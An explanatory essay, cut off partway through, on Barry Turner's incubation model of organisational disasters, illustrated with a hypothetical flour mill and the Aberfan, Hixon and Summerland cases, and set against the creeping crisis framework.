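# Incubation Periods and Creeping Crises: Two Explanations of Why Organisations Miss Slowly Building Risk

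## What did Barry Turner study, and what was new about it?

Barry Turner (1937–1995) was a British sociologist who studied how large accidents come about inside organisations. In a thesis, two articles and a book, all from 1976 to 1978, Turner argued that such accidents develop long before they happen. Often over several years, events occur that conflict with what people in the organisation believe about its hazards, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Turner called this stage the incubation period. The theory built around it is the incubation model, which safety researchers often call *Man-Made Disasters*, after the book.

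### Accidents, disasters and crises

Turner distinguished accidents from disasters by what came before the event. In passages from his 1978 book that Bills, Costello and Cattani quote in *Barry Turner* (2023), an incident counts more as an accident if its only cause is a wrong response to a warning that somebody had recognised. A train driver who sees a red signal and drives past it would be an example. Before a disaster, so much has already gone wrong that the nature of the last error hardly matters.

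The book's second edition kept Turner's fuller definition, which the Portuguese-language slides *A incubação dos desastres* summarise. He defines a disaster as an event, concentrated in time and place, that threatens a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of one with major unintended consequences, because precautions that people had accepted as adequate have collapsed. The collapse of these precautions is the most important element. A heavy loss that everybody expected would fit the definition badly, because no trusted precaution failed.

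*Crisis* is a looser word. Researchers mostly use it for a serious threat that forces people to make decisions quickly and with too little information. A crisis may pass without damage, and a disaster may end before anyone treats it as a crisis.

Two more terms recur in this literature. A public inquiry is an official investigation that a government sets up after a grave event. It hears witnesses, examines documents and publishes a report with recommendations. A sociotechnical system is a set of people, rules and equipment that work together so closely that nobody can explain what happens by looking at the machinery alone. The safety of a coal mine, for example, depends on its fans and winding gear, but also on the shift pattern, what supervisors write in the log and whether anybody reads it.

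### Disaster research before Turner

Sociologists had studied disasters for half a century, though mostly from the moment of impact onwards. The encyclopedia entry *Disaster Research* traces the field back to Samuel Prince's 1920 dissertation on the social changes that followed the explosion of a munitions ship in the harbour of Halifax, Canada. Continuous work began only in the early 1950s, because American military planners wanted to know how civilians might react to nuclear or biological attack. Peacetime disasters were the closest substitute available. Fieldwork over the following decades corrected some popular beliefs by showing that people caught in a disaster rarely panic and that survivors do much of the early search and rescue themselves, though organisations cope rather worse.

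The subject gained a permanent research centre in 1963, when the Disaster Research Center opened at Ohio State University. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, says the centre studies how groups and communities prepare for disasters, respond to them and recover. That summary does not mention the origins of disasters. The encyclopedia entry's working definition also omits them, describing disasters as "relatively sudden occasions" when a perceived threat disrupts routines and people have to improvise. Someone who starts from this definition has no particular reason to study the ten years before a disaster.

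Engineers studied the causes of accidents, as did psychologists and safety officers who worked in industry. Swuste, van Gulijk and colleagues (2015) reviewed their writings in *Developments in the Safety Science Domain and in Safety Management*. From the early twentieth century, the usual explanation was the "unsafe act" of a careless worker, and the usual remedy was better training and selection. This view remained dominant long after the Second World War.

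Larger chemical plants, nuclear reactors and spacecraft then led to a second approach, which focused on the reliability of equipment. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis, the engineer instead takes each part in turn and asks what would happen if it broke. Both techniques are good at finding a weak valve, but in their original form they had no obvious place for a manager's mistaken belief that the valve did not matter.

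Safety specialists had begun to move away from this before Turner published. Swuste, Van Gulijk and colleagues (2014) reviewed the three decades after the war in *Occupational safety theories, models and metaphors* and found that attention gradually shifted from victims' behaviour to the task they were doing, and then to management. In 1971 the safety writer Dan Petersen described unsafe acts as symptoms of faulty management. Two years later W. G. Johnson, whose work the US Atomic Energy Commission took up, wrote that accidents have many causes and develop over a relatively long sequence of changes and errors. So the basic idea that accidents take time to develop was not Turner's alone.

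### From the factory floor to the inquiry report

Turner was a sociologist of factories before he studied disasters. His early research was on batch production, where a plant makes many intermediate products and planning is so hard that foremen and middle managers settle problems, including safety problems, as they come up. In *Exploring the Industrial Subculture* (1971) he described the codes and rituals of industrial workplaces and how newcomers learn them. A researcher with that background is likely to ask what everyone in a workplace had been taking for granted before an accident.

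By 1974 Turner was presenting material on the organisational preconditions of disasters to an Open University seminar on systems failures. He completed his doctoral thesis, *The Failure of Foresight*, at the University of Exeter in 1976 and published two articles the same year. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three cases: the colliery tip that slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, a collision between an express train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in Staffordshire, and a fire at a resort on the Isle of Man. He wanted to find the conditions under which "large-scale intelligence failures" develop, where intelligence means the gathering and use of information. He hoped the analysis would also apply to failures of foresight in which nobody dies. The other article, *The Development of Disasters*, presented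 the sequence model, which divides the course of a disaster into stages, from ordinary beliefs about hazards to the revision of those beliefs afterwards.

According to Swuste and colleagues, Turner extended his study to 84 accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). The reports came from British inquiries over an 11-year period and covered civil aviation, railways, shipping, mining and other industries. Turner died in 1995, and the psychologist Nick Pidgeon, who had written with him since the 1980s, completed a second edition from the notes he left. That edition (Turner and Pidgeon, 1997) kept the basic model and added a final chapter on newer events and research.

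Turner used grounded theory, a method the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss had set out in 1967. In grounded theory, the researcher starts with the material, rather than with a hypothesis to test as in much social research, and labels each passage according to what is happening in it. Labels that recur become categories. The researcher compares the passages in each category, sharpens its definition and then looks for links between categories. For example, one report might mention residents who got a dismissive reply to their letters about a hazard, and another might mention a contractor whose query was also dismissed. Those passages could form the start of a category such as "neglect of outside complaints", which appears in Turner's 1976 article.

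This had a large advantage for Turner's purpose, because categories based on rules, memos and complaints can apply across industries. A mine and an airliner both involve these things but share hardly any components, so an engineer's analysis of one is little help in understanding the other. Le Coze (2021), in *In the Footsteps of Turner*, argues that Turner also improved the method and saw some of its limits early, including the problem of how a theory connects to its data. Other grounded theorists did not fully address those limits until the 1990s and 2000s.

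Inquiry reports are convenient material because investigators have already found the letters and questioned the witnesses, often in several organisations at once. But investigators write knowing how things ended, and they differ in how hard they look at management. After an explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 workers in 1974, the official report described the managers as safety-conscious. Swuste and colleagues find this surprisingly mild, since other writers saw very low standards and a preference for production over safety. A collection of inquiries also contains only failures, and leaves out organisations that had the same troubles but avoided disaster. Turner knew about at least part of the difficulty, and warned readers not to judge decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

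### Turner's question

Chris Ansell writes in *Disaster Incubation* that Turner was guided by the question of what stops people from obtaining warnings and using them in time to prevent a large accident, and quotes a version of it from the 1978 book. The question covers cases in which nobody had the information, but most of Turner's answers concern information that somebody had but that led to nothing.

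Turner regarded the last error before a failure as relatively unimportant and asked how knowledge had been spread around the organisations in the years leading up to it. This question directs an investigator to those years, whereas someone looking for a broken part or a culprit works back from the moment of failure and can stop at the first sufficient cause.

Turner also concluded that "large-scale disasters need time, resources and organization if they are to occur", and he thought it most unlikely that chance alone could cause one. One person's mistake seldom does great damage in a place that people believed to be safe, unless a large organisation unwittingly gives the mistake time and resources. If the mistake is made near the centre of a hierarchy, everyone further down carries it out in an orderly way.

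Diane Vaughan, a sociologist known for her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, regards the long gestation period as Turner's real intellectual breakthrough. In a passage that Bills and colleagues reprint, she also calls him the first to demonstrate that technical, social, institutional and administrative arrangements can together systematically produce disasters. That claim needs some care, given what Petersen and Johnson had already written. In 1973 Johnson had already described the long sequence of errors. But according to Swuste and colleagues, the audit technique that grew out of Johnson's work was based on a logical scheme of what a safe organisation must do, not on systematic research. Turner had dozens of documented cases from unrelated industries, and he found patterns in shared beliefs as much as in management controls. By the late 1980s, about a decade after Turner,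 some disaster sociologists had reached a related view, treating disasters as the visible result of weaknesses already present in a society.

How far Turner moved away from blaming people is disputed. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, in *Global Concept* (2019), a chapter of the OHS Body of Knowledge, an Australian handbook for safety professionals, objects that the theory offers little explanation of incubation beyond "collective human deficiencies" such as wrong assumptions and unheeded warnings. On this reading, Turner merely shifted the blame from careless workers to careless organisations. The objection has some force against Turner's categories, several of which name failings of perception or nerve, but less against the book as a whole. Turner also wrote that powerful groups get to specify which hazards count and which precautions suffice, and that investigators should study how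 a way of reasoning becomes embedded in an organisation's procedures and habits. Both points help explain why sensible people overlook things, though he developed the one about power much less than the rest.

### A slow reception

The book made little impression on mainstream sociology at first. Vaughan recalls that other scholars seldom cited it and that its "cult following" recommended it by word of mouth. Andrew Hale, a safety scientist, remembers Turner as a big influence on the much smaller field of safety research, arriving at the right moment with a point of view that was new to engineers and psychologists.

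Even scholars working on similar problems missed or ignored the book. The sociologist Charles Perrow did not cite Turner in *Normal Accidents* (1984), another founding work on accidents in complex technology. Bills and colleagues, who compare the two authors, point out that the enlarged edition of 1999 did not cite him either. Perrow certainly knew of Turner's work by then, because he had credited him with an idea about accident investigations in a 1994 article. Perrow also described Turner's book as the earliest attempt to think about disasters in organisational terms, but added that he and Turner had little in common.

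Turner became more widely known after the second edition. In *Foresights of Failure*, Weick (1998) attributed the book's lasting influence partly to Turner's habit of explaining the same events in several overlapping ways. In *Man-made disasters*, Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000) called the model "seminal". Pidgeon was not a neutral judge, but others agreed. The psychologist James Reason, whose own account of accidents became the best known in the field, credited Turner with laying the groundwork for understanding organisational breakdowns. A US government website on patient safety now lists Turner and Pidgeon's edition as a classic for medical readers who want lessons from other industries.

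In 2020 Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard drew on the idea of incubation to develop the creeping crisis framework, which deals with slowly growing threats that people may well know about but still do too little to stop. Their framework and Turner's model explain the same kind of failure differently, and the recent record of AI developers and the governments that oversee them offers a way to compare the two.

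## What happens during an incubation period?

Incubation is the second of six stages in Turner's sequence. At every stage, Turner tracked both the physical events and people's beliefs about them, because the kind of disaster he described develops from a gap between the two.

Suppose a company owns six flour mills. Everyone who works there knows that flour dust hanging in the air can explode.

### The six stages

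Turner called the first stage the "notionally normal" starting point. It consists of accepted beliefs about the world and its hazards, and the precautions that follow from them. Choularton (2001), in *Complex learning*, a study of what organisations learn from disasters, notes that some of these precautions are in laws and codes of practice and others are only customs. For example, before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef off Alaska in 1989, people believed that the navigation and piloting arrangements for tankers leaving Prince William Sound were adequate. The stage is only notionally normal because such beliefs may already be wrong, or may become wrong without anybody noticing. At the invented mills, people believe that extraction fans catch most of the dust and that cleaning the roof beams every fourteen days deals with the rest. Head office wrote the fourteen-day rule years ago,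 and it suited the wheat the company bought at the time.

During the incubation period, conditions change while people's beliefs about them stay almost the same. The company's buyers switch to a drier wheat that gives off more dust. At one mill the filters start to clog twice as often, and the fitters blame a new filter supplier. A neighbour complains about a white film on her car, so the office sends her a car wash voucher. The cleaner needs longer to do the beams, so the supervisor books overtime. Everyone has a sensible explanation for what they noticed, but nobody has noticed that dust now builds up faster than the rule allows for. Turner attributed such oversights to "false assumptions, poor communications, cultural lag, and misplaced optimism". Macrae quotes Turner's sentence in *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters* as a fair description of a much later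 hospital scandal.

The third stage is the precipitating event. A conveyor bearing overheats and ignites a puff of dust inside its housing. The bearing has overheated before and left only a smell of burning, but this time the small blast shakes the dust off the beams and into the air. According to the slides in *A incubação dos desastres*, only a few dissidents, if anyone, can predict such an event, and because it is physical, everyone else has to accept that they must think again. It is also linked to many of the earlier discrepant events. At the mill, people now see that the clogged filters, the dirty car and the cleaner's overtime were all signs of the same problem.

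Onset, the fourth stage, covers the direct consequences of the failed precautions. These consequences vary in speed, intensity and area, and may follow the precipitating event at once or arrive as a series of surprises, each requiring a new adjustment. At the mill, the cloud of dust from the beams ignites and the second explosion brings down the top floor. In the abstract of his 1976 article, Turner wrote that onset comes with "a degree of cultural collapse", meaning that people can no longer rely on their old beliefs about the hazard. *The Failure of Foresight* (2022), a blog review of the 1978 book, goes too far for many cases when it describes the consequences as ones that nobody had believed possible. The millers knew that flour explodes, but did not believe it could happen while the fans were running and the cleaning was up to date.

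During the fifth stage, rescue and salvage, people revise their beliefs quickly and roughly, just enough to act. The mill's manager tells the firefighters that the top floor is empty because the shift plan shows nobody there, but then somebody remembers the cleaner's overtime. By evening, head office has closed the other five mills without knowing why the first one exploded. Rescue can also expose further precautions that existed mainly on paper. Choularton recounts that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the clean-up barge that the pipeline operator had to keep ready was not operational. People also start looking for someone to blame, usually well before they have good evidence.

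The last stage is full cultural readjustment. An inquiry or other investigation works out what happened, and people change their beliefs and precautions to fit the findings. Inspectors at the mills measure the dust, trace it to the new wheat, and recommend heat sensors on the bearings and a limit on how thick the dust may lie. These rules then become the accepted starting point for whatever happens next.

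The word "full" is optimistic. Choularton distinguishes superficial from deeper learning, using organisational theorist Chris Argyris's terms, single-loop and double-loop learning. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, putting a warning buoy above the reef would have been single-loop learning, because it deals only with the immediate cause. Double-loop learning would have meant asking why ships in the Sound had systematically breached safety protocols, for instance by no longer using tugs to guide them out.

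Organisations can take a long time to learn even simple lessons. In May 1979 a DC-10 airliner lost an engine and its mounting on take-off from Chicago. The damage made panels on the front edge of the left wing retract and disabled two warning systems, and 273 people died in the crash. A similar accident had happened in Pakistan in 1977, and the problem recurred in 1981 and 1982. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually fitted a preventive device that cost a few thousand dollars and took a few hours to install. Pidgeon and O'Leary name two common obstacles to learning from disasters: difficulties with information, and blame combined with organisational politics.

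### What belongs to the incubation network

Turner's explanation of a disaster leaves out many of the things that go wrong beforehand. He used the term incubation network for the chains of events it includes. In a passage from the 1978 book reprinted by Bills and colleagues, he restricted the network to chains that are discrepant, meaning that they conflict with what people believe, and that people either fail to perceive or misperceive. The clogged filters meet both conditions, because they conflicted with the belief that the dust was under control and the fitters misread them. A broken stair that everyone knows about and steps over is excluded. So is an event that fits what people already believe, even if it later turns out to have contributed to the disaster.

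The slides clarify the boundary of incubation by comparing Turner's network with a model by the researcher Lawrence, who listed the ways a person can fail to respond to a sign of danger. The person may not perceive the sign, may not recognise that it means danger, or may misjudge how serious the danger is. These failures all belong to incubation, but a bad response after the person has perceived the sign, understood it and judged the risk correctly does not.

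The DC-10 shows why an incubation period should include misjudged risks. McDonnell Douglas badly underestimated the danger of a weakness in the aircraft. According to Choularton, the company knew about the weakness before any of the accidents but estimated the chance of trouble at one in a billion.

Turner's distinction between accidents and disasters depends on this boundary. Suppose the bearing at the mill has an alarm. The operator hears it and knows the conveyor must stop, but keeps it running to finish the batch. If the beams are clean, the result is a small fire in the housing, and the operator's decision explains most of it. Turner would call this an accident, and better training or an automatic cut-out would probably prevent the next one.

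When the beams are loaded with dust, the same decision explains much less. A welder's spark or a broken lamp could have set off the same explosion the following week. Replacing the bearing in time would have delayed the disaster but left the conditions for it in place. This is why the last error mattered so little to Turner. The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to which kind of event occurred. Turner wrote that accidents and disasters can be meaningfully compared only by their incubation networks. He also presented the difference between them as one of likelihood, so mixed cases are to be expected.

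A weakness of the criterion is that it does not specify whose perception counts. Macrae applies Turner's theory to Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where appalling failures of care built up over several years. Between January and March 2007, staff filed about one report a day about unsafe staffing levels. These staff had recognised the danger, but the managers and regulators responsible for safety did not combine the information available to them into a meaningful picture. If the staff's perception counts, the reports were recognised warnings and drop out of the network, but they stay in if the perception of the managers and regulators counts.

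Macrae treats the case as incubation, which seems the better reading. A warning can change a precaution only if somebody with the power to make the change understands the warning, and the slides' exception for dissidents suggests that Turner expected a few people to know better than the rest. However, this reading requires an investigator to find out what the managers understood at the time. If they fully understood the danger and did nothing, Turner's criterion excludes their failure, even though it is the kind that most needs explaining.

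### Energy, misinformation and the anti-task

Howd (2018) took the title *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation* from a formula by her husband, Turner. Energy can be read as anything that does damage when it gets loose, such as steam under pressure, a heap of mining waste on a hillside or flour in the air. Misinformation means false beliefs among the people in charge of it. Disaster needs both. A mill whose managers have accurate beliefs about dust can handle dangerous material for decades, while an office with false beliefs about its stationery only wastes some money. The formula is a slogan that can't be used to calculate anything, but it does explain why Turner looked for disasters in places where people rely on paperwork to control large physical forces.

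His systems argument concerns how a small piece of misinformation can misdirect so much energy. For example, head office sets the fourteen-day cleaning interval for all six mills. The managers follow it, contractors sign for each clean and auditors confirm the signatures. Every check compares the work with the same outdated rule, so the work passes. If each mill set its own interval, one manager might choose badly, but only that mill would be dangerous, and its dusty beams would look odd to anyone who had visited the others. Under the shared rule, the dust is equally thick everywhere, so visitors to several mills find nothing unusual.

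Turner called such an orderly but unwanted outcome an "anti-task" and attributed its scale to "the amplifying power of any ordered organizational hierarchy". He also thought that the more extensive a system that seeks order becomes, the greater its potential for "the orderly dissemination of unintended consequences" (quoted by Howd).

In later work, part of which Bills and colleagues reprint, Turner argued that most accidents have at least six or seven starting points, and that existing technical and social arrangements strongly constrain the consequences of an error. The error travels along existing routes, so its effects follow the layout of whatever parts of the system it does not destroy. An investigator can therefore expect to find regularities in what looks like chaos. At the mills, the excess dust would appear wherever the purchasing department had sent the new wheat, and the false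 reassurance wherever head office had sent the rule.

This is also why Turner thinks chance alone is most unlikely to cause a large disaster. As a rough calculation, which is not Turner's own, suppose a disaster needs six faults, each present by chance on one day in a hundred. If the faults are independent, all six coincide on one day in a trillion, or about once in 2.7 billion years. During an incubation period, however, nobody notices the faults, so nobody repairs them, and each can last until the others have developed. Several may also share a cause, as the clogged filters and the loaded beams both come from the dry wheat.

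Perrow replies directly to this in *Normal Accidents*. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that a nuclear reactor has millions of interacting parts and billions of ways for trivial faults to combine, so some billion-to-one coincidences are almost inevitable. By the same arithmetic, if a billion different combinations of six faults could wreck the plant, one of them would occur roughly every three years. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where several unremarkable faults combined. In Downer's summary, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system, the backup valves were closed, a hanging tag hid the light that would have revealed this, and a relief valve failed while its own indicator gave a false reading.

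But Three Mile Island is a less clear example of pure chance than it first appears. The *Failure of Foresight* review points out that several similar near misses had occurred at other nuclear plants in the years before. The closed backup valves and hidden warning light are also the kind of thing Turner would have put in an incubation network, since they conflicted with what the operators believed about their defences and nobody noticed. Turner denied only that disasters arise *solely* from random events, so this case does not refute him. His claim looks safer for a colliery or a flour mill than for a reactor, where far more combinations are possible.

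### How an inquiry changes the problem

Turner described the problems that people face before a disaster as ill-structured. Such problems have "vague, non-quantifiable goals", in words Howd reproduces, and no ready routines for solving them. A well-structured problem has a clear goal and a known way of reaching it. Before the explosion, the mill's staff had clogged filters, an annoyed neighbour and a rising overtime bill. They had no reason to treat these as one problem or to connect them with explosions. The inquiry instead asks how thick dust from this wheat can lie before a small ignition becomes a large one, which is a question with a numerical answer.

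The conversion is useful, and Turner saw it as part of cultural readjustment. Managers can teach a limit on dust, inspectors can check it, and people who never heard of the explosion can follow it. But he also saw a drawback, because recommendations address "the well-structured problem defined and revealed by the disaster", whereas the people involved had faced something much vaguer. The company's next disaster may have nothing to do with dust. It will probably begin with another set of minor irritations that all have sensible explanations, and the dust limit will not help anyone interpret them.

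Perrow credited this idea to Turner in 1994, when he called the conversion an "infrequent, but perverse" barrier to learning. It is hard to see why it should be infrequent, since an inquiry has to define a problem before it can recommend anything, and defining a problem means deciding what to leave out. In a review reprinted in *Barry Turner*, Perrow himself described a diagram, based on Turner's work, of the 1965 accident at Cambrian Colliery. The diagram showed that the investigating committee had ignored some of the more important failures.

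The conversion also changes how the past looks. Once the inquiry has identified dust as the problem, every clogged filter looks like a warning about dust. The report lists a dozen such warnings on consecutive pages, but at the time they were scattered over three years and several offices, among thousands of other maintenance notes and complaints. Macrae argues that information works as a warning only for a manager who has some idea of what it might be a warning of, and before the explosion nobody at the mill had that idea. Turner made the same point: "Not every failure which is obvious now, would be obvious before the disaster." Some critics go further and ask whether the incubation period itself appears only in hindsight.

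One partial remedy is to investigate before the problem takes its tidy form. Turner suggested near misses as a source of comparative data, and *A incubação dos desastres* notes that researchers can apply the six stages to them. At the mill, the earlier smell of burning from the bearing was a near miss. Anyone who had asked why no disaster followed would have had to look beyond the bearing to the dust around it, and might have found that the beams had been cleaned the day before.

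## Why do the warning signs go unnoticed?

In his 1976 article, Turner compared the years before a landslide, a rail crash and a fire, and listed seven features the cases had in common. In the 1978 book, he grouped these features into four classes according to why people miss or misread the events of an incubation period. *Barry Turner* reproduces both lists.

### Seven features in four classes

The largest class of reasons why warning signs go unnoticed concerns mistaken assumptions. It includes rigid beliefs shared across an institution, decoy phenomena and disregard of outsiders' complaints. A decoy phenomenon is a visible, lesser problem that draws attention away from a more dangerous one. People who have dealt with the decoy sincerely believe they have dealt with the hazard. Staff disregard outsiders' complaints for a similar reason: they are sure of their beliefs, so they have little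 reason to think a member of the public knows better.

Another class of reasons is difficulty in handling information. In a complex situation, people have to pick out a few important facts from a lot of noise. Turner also included strangers in this class, meaning visitors and trespassers who make a hazard worse. An organisation can brief its staff, but it knows little about who will arrive from outside, what they understand or what they will do.

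Another kind of missed warning sign is a broken rule that nobody notices. People may not know the rule exists, or it may be so out of date that nobody takes it seriously. Turner saw this as accepted precautions lagging behind current conditions.

The last class is a reluctance to fear the worst. People play down a danger as it emerges and fail to act when things start to go wrong.

The classes are based on why a warning was missed, so one event can belong to several of them. A manager might dismiss a letter partly because it came from a resident, partly because it arrived with fifty others, and partly because the possibility it raised was too unpleasant to consider.

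### Aberfan, 1966

On 21 October 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountainside in South Wales into the village of Aberfan. It engulfed a junior school and a row of houses, killing 116 children and 28 adults. The heap, known as Tip 7, belonged to the National Coal Board, the public corporation that ran Britain's mines. Water had built up inside it, and a small slip disturbed the saturated waste and turned it to liquid. A tribunal led by the judge Edmund Davies heard 136 witnesses over 76 days and left an unusually full record of the preceding years.

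People in the district had seen tips slide before. In December 1939 about 180,000 tons of waste from a tip at Cilfynydd, five miles from Aberfan, crossed a main road and blocked the River Taff, but by luck nobody died. In *Aberfan*, the landslide specialist Dave Petley (2016) quotes the tribunal's account of what happened next. An engineer at the company that owned the tip wrote an illustrated memorandum about sliding tips. The tribunal thought that following the memorandum's advice would probably have prevented the 1966 disaster. One copy went to Clifford Jones, who later became the Coal Board's mechanical engineer for the division, but the memorandum lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. Jones already had a document he badly needed, which is one of Turner's information difficulties in its simplest form.

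The next slide was at Aberfan itself, where Tip 4 ran about 500 metres down the mountain in October 1944 and left a scar still visible in 1966. Yet nearly all the tribunal's witnesses denied ever having thought that a slide could reach the village. One of them, Geoffrey Morgan, also conceded that nobody can predict how far a large tip on a mountainside will go once it slips. He and the others knew that tips slide, but they held a rigid belief that a slide would stop short of the houses.

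The Coal Board started Tip 7 in 1958 on top of a stream marked on Ordnance Survey maps. In testimony reproduced by the website *Aberfan remembered* (2016), a tip worker agreed that even a lawyer out for a country walk could not have missed the stream or the nearby spring. According to a 1966 newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, the Attorney General explained to the inquiry that the officials who chose the site had not considered the maps.

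Outsiders began complaining in July 1959. In 1963 the council in Merthyr Tydfil, the nearest town, wrote to the Board about "Danger from Coal Slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". The Board's area mechanical engineer claimed to have inspected the tip in response, but according to the political scientist Iain McLean, he had not. A year later a councillor, Mrs Williams, told the town's planning committee that the whole school could be at risk if the tip moved. An MP, David Gibson-Watt, quoted her in a parliamentary debate after the disaster (Hansard, 1967).

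The council's letters were about slurry, which acted as a decoy by drawing attention away from the risk that the tip itself would slide. The Board had been putting tailings, the fine wet waste from cleaning coal, on Tip 7, and residents could see slurry running down the hillside. The Board eventually stopped putting tailings there, and the colliery managers' counsel told the tribunal that the managers then believed the hazard had gone. However, according to the expert evidence, there would have been a major slide even if the tip had contained no tailings. By acting on the problem that people complained about most, the Board probably made its staff less worried about the tip. Mrs Williams was an exception among the complainants, because she had asked what would happen if the tip itself moved.

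Tip 7 had already moved. In November 1963 W. R. King, a union official, saw a hole 80 or 90 yards wide in the middle of it. The men kept tipping waste into the hole, which the tribunal regarded as the action most likely to cause another slide. Over the next three years they kept adding waste, but the point of the tip advanced only about eight feet while its foot crept down the mountain.

The movement was easy to see in the final months. Two witnesses used a dead tree as a marker and judged that the foot of the tip advanced 20 to 30 feet in the last six months. The top often sank up to four feet, and a few times ten or twelve. The tribunal concluded that men at the colliery had probably doubted the tip's stability for some weeks, and that the manager could still have averted the disaster by alerting his superiors. This is a clear case of minimising an emerging danger. Each sinking that did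 no harm may also have made the next one seem more normal, which Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance.

Two of the seven features fit Aberfan less well. Strangers mattered less there than in the other two cases, and no one could have broken regulations on tip safety, because Britain had none. British law had not caught up with the danger of the tips. Only South Africa and part of West Germany had laws on tip safety, and the Coal Board had no tipping policy of its own.

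The good fit of the other five features shows that they are specific enough to match to dated events. It is not independent evidence for Turner's list, because Aberfan was one of the cases he derived it from. The tribunal was fair to blame "ignorance, ineptitude and a failure in communications", but that finding is much less useful than Turner's list to an investigator deciding where to look next time.

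### Four kinds of missing information

Turner thought that "they lacked the information" could describe four different situations before a disaster. In one of them, nobody has the information. At Aberfan, the information was available, since the spring under the tip was visible from the path and the stream was on the map. But Lord Robens, the Coal Board's chairman, told a television reporter within two days of the slide that it had been impossible to know about the spring, according to AGU (2016), a post on the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog. If he had been right, it would have been hard to blame anyone for the choice of site.

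People may also have information without realising how important it is, because they are busy, they feel safe, or the sign is one of many. The men who watched the top of Tip 7 sink knew more about its condition than anyone at headquarters, but for most of that time they treated the sinking as a nuisance of the job.

Alternatively, several people may each have part of the information, but nobody puts it together. In 1964 the memorandum was in a drawer, the council had copies of its own letters, the tip workers knew about the hole, and anyone could buy the map. Someone with all four pieces of information would have seen that a waterlogged tip that had already slipped once stood above a school, in a district where such tips had travelled hundreds of metres.

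The problem is hardest to remedy when information is available but does not fit people's current understanding. The tribunal found that many witnesses had been oblivious to what was in front of them, and compared them to "moles being asked about the habits of birds" because they had spent their working lives thinking about dangers underground.

These situations need different remedies. Research helps when nobody knows something, and a lighter workload may help people who have not had time to think about what they know. Better communication helps when the information is scattered. None of these would have helped the moles much, because they needed a different idea of what a tip could do.

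Turner also asked why people fail to use available information. *Organizational disasters*, by the information scientist Chun Wei Choo (2008), summarises Turner's reasons from the book's second edition. The information may be buried in irrelevant material, or it may arrive only when the crisis has begun. The person who receives it may respond passively, for example by acknowledging a letter and filing it. Or that person may be unable to combine it creatively with what is already known, so putting all the documents together does not guarantee that anybody will see the connection.

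### Variable disjunction and the Hixon collision, 1968

Turner found scattered information so often in his cases that he named it "variable disjunction of information". It exists when several parties deal with one problem but are "unable to obtain precisely the same information" about it, and so interpret it differently. According to Choo, Turner often found it where groups in separate organisations handled a large problem whose limits were hard to specify. Turner added, in a passage of the book that Howd quotes, that it is likely when the problem is ill-structured.

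Warning signs can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding anything. Each party can reach a sensible conclusion from the information it has without suspecting that anything is missing. Turner and Pidgeon therefore advised investigators to examine how information was distributed before a disaster and what boundaries stopped it from flowing, as well as how much there was.

The collision at Hixon in Staffordshire is a good example. On 6 January 1968 an express train travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a 148-foot road transporter that was carrying a 120-ton electrical transformer over a level crossing. Eleven people died and 45 were injured. British Railways had converted the crossing to automatic half-barriers the previous July. With these, an approaching train sets off lights and bells and lowers the barriers, and no crossing keeper checks that the road is clear.

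Six parties had some of the information needed to prevent the collision:

| Party | Information it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| British Railways | The warning time, and the rule that drivers of slow loads must telephone the signalman before crossing | An effective way of telling those drivers |
| Robert Wynn and Sons, the haulier | A near miss on a similar crossing in 1966 | An explanation of the telephone rule when it raised the matter with British Railways |
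| Ministry of Transport | The route, which it had approved | Any mention of the crossing in the route description |
| English Electric, the transformer's maker | The location of the crossing | Any warning about it, since the transport chief mentioned it to the driver only as a landmark |
| Police escort | The existence of automatic crossings in the county | The short warning time, and the fact that a main line ran through Hixon |
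| The driver in charge of the transporter | The sight of the police car crossing safely | Any instructions about automatic crossings |

Simple arithmetic was enough to show the danger. The transporter had slowed to about two miles an hour and needed roughly a minute to get across. The train triggered the warning 1,000 yards away and covered that distance in about 27 seconds. In *Safety last*, a magazine article by a philosopher and an engine driver, Palmer and Stuart (1968) calculated from the inquiry report that the train driver needed about a mile to stop but could not see the crossing until he was 300 yards away.

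Wynn's had come close to working this out 14 months earlier, in November 1966, when one of its transporters became stuck on an automatic crossing at Leominster and got clear only just in time. The company wrote to British Railways that the warning was too short. A senior manager replied that Wynn's had created the hazard itself, and did not mention the telephone. Commercial Motor's *hixon crash report* quotes the inquiry's view that the reply was "remarkable for its arrogance and lack of insight", and that a fuller answer would in all probability have prevented the collision. The exchange fits Turner's category of disregarded outside complaints almost exactly, although the outsider was another large company rather than a worried resident.

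The police officers did not know the area, having started traffic duty in that division only five days earlier. British Railways had sent leaflets about the crossing to local police stations, but these were displayed for the public to pick up. It had also put the telephone rule on a roadside notice that drivers could hardly read from a moving vehicle. As the transporter went over, its crew were adjusting the height of the trailer to clear both the track and the overhead electric lines. The lines were a real hazard, but they probably also served as a decoy by giving the men something visible to be careful about.

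The inquiry put most of the blame on Wynn's directors, who had known about Leominster and still gave their drivers no instructions. This seems reasonable, but even a well-instructed driver would have been the only safeguard, even though five other parties also had relevant information. Variable disjunction explains how the crossing's safety came to depend on one telephone call.

### Strangers and a waived rule at Summerland, 1973

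On 2 August 1973 a fire killed 50 people at Summerland, a large indoor leisure centre in Douglas, on the Isle of Man. It began when boys who were smoking set light to a disused kiosk beside the building. The fire spread through an outer wall and then reached the acrylic sheeting that covered much of the upper walls and roof. Staff were slow to call the fire brigade and start an evacuation, and some emergency doors were locked.

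Strangers made the hazard worse in two ways. The boys started the fire, and the building was full of holidaymakers who did not know where the exits were and had no reason to. A leisure centre exists to attract such visitors, so its managers should have expected this.

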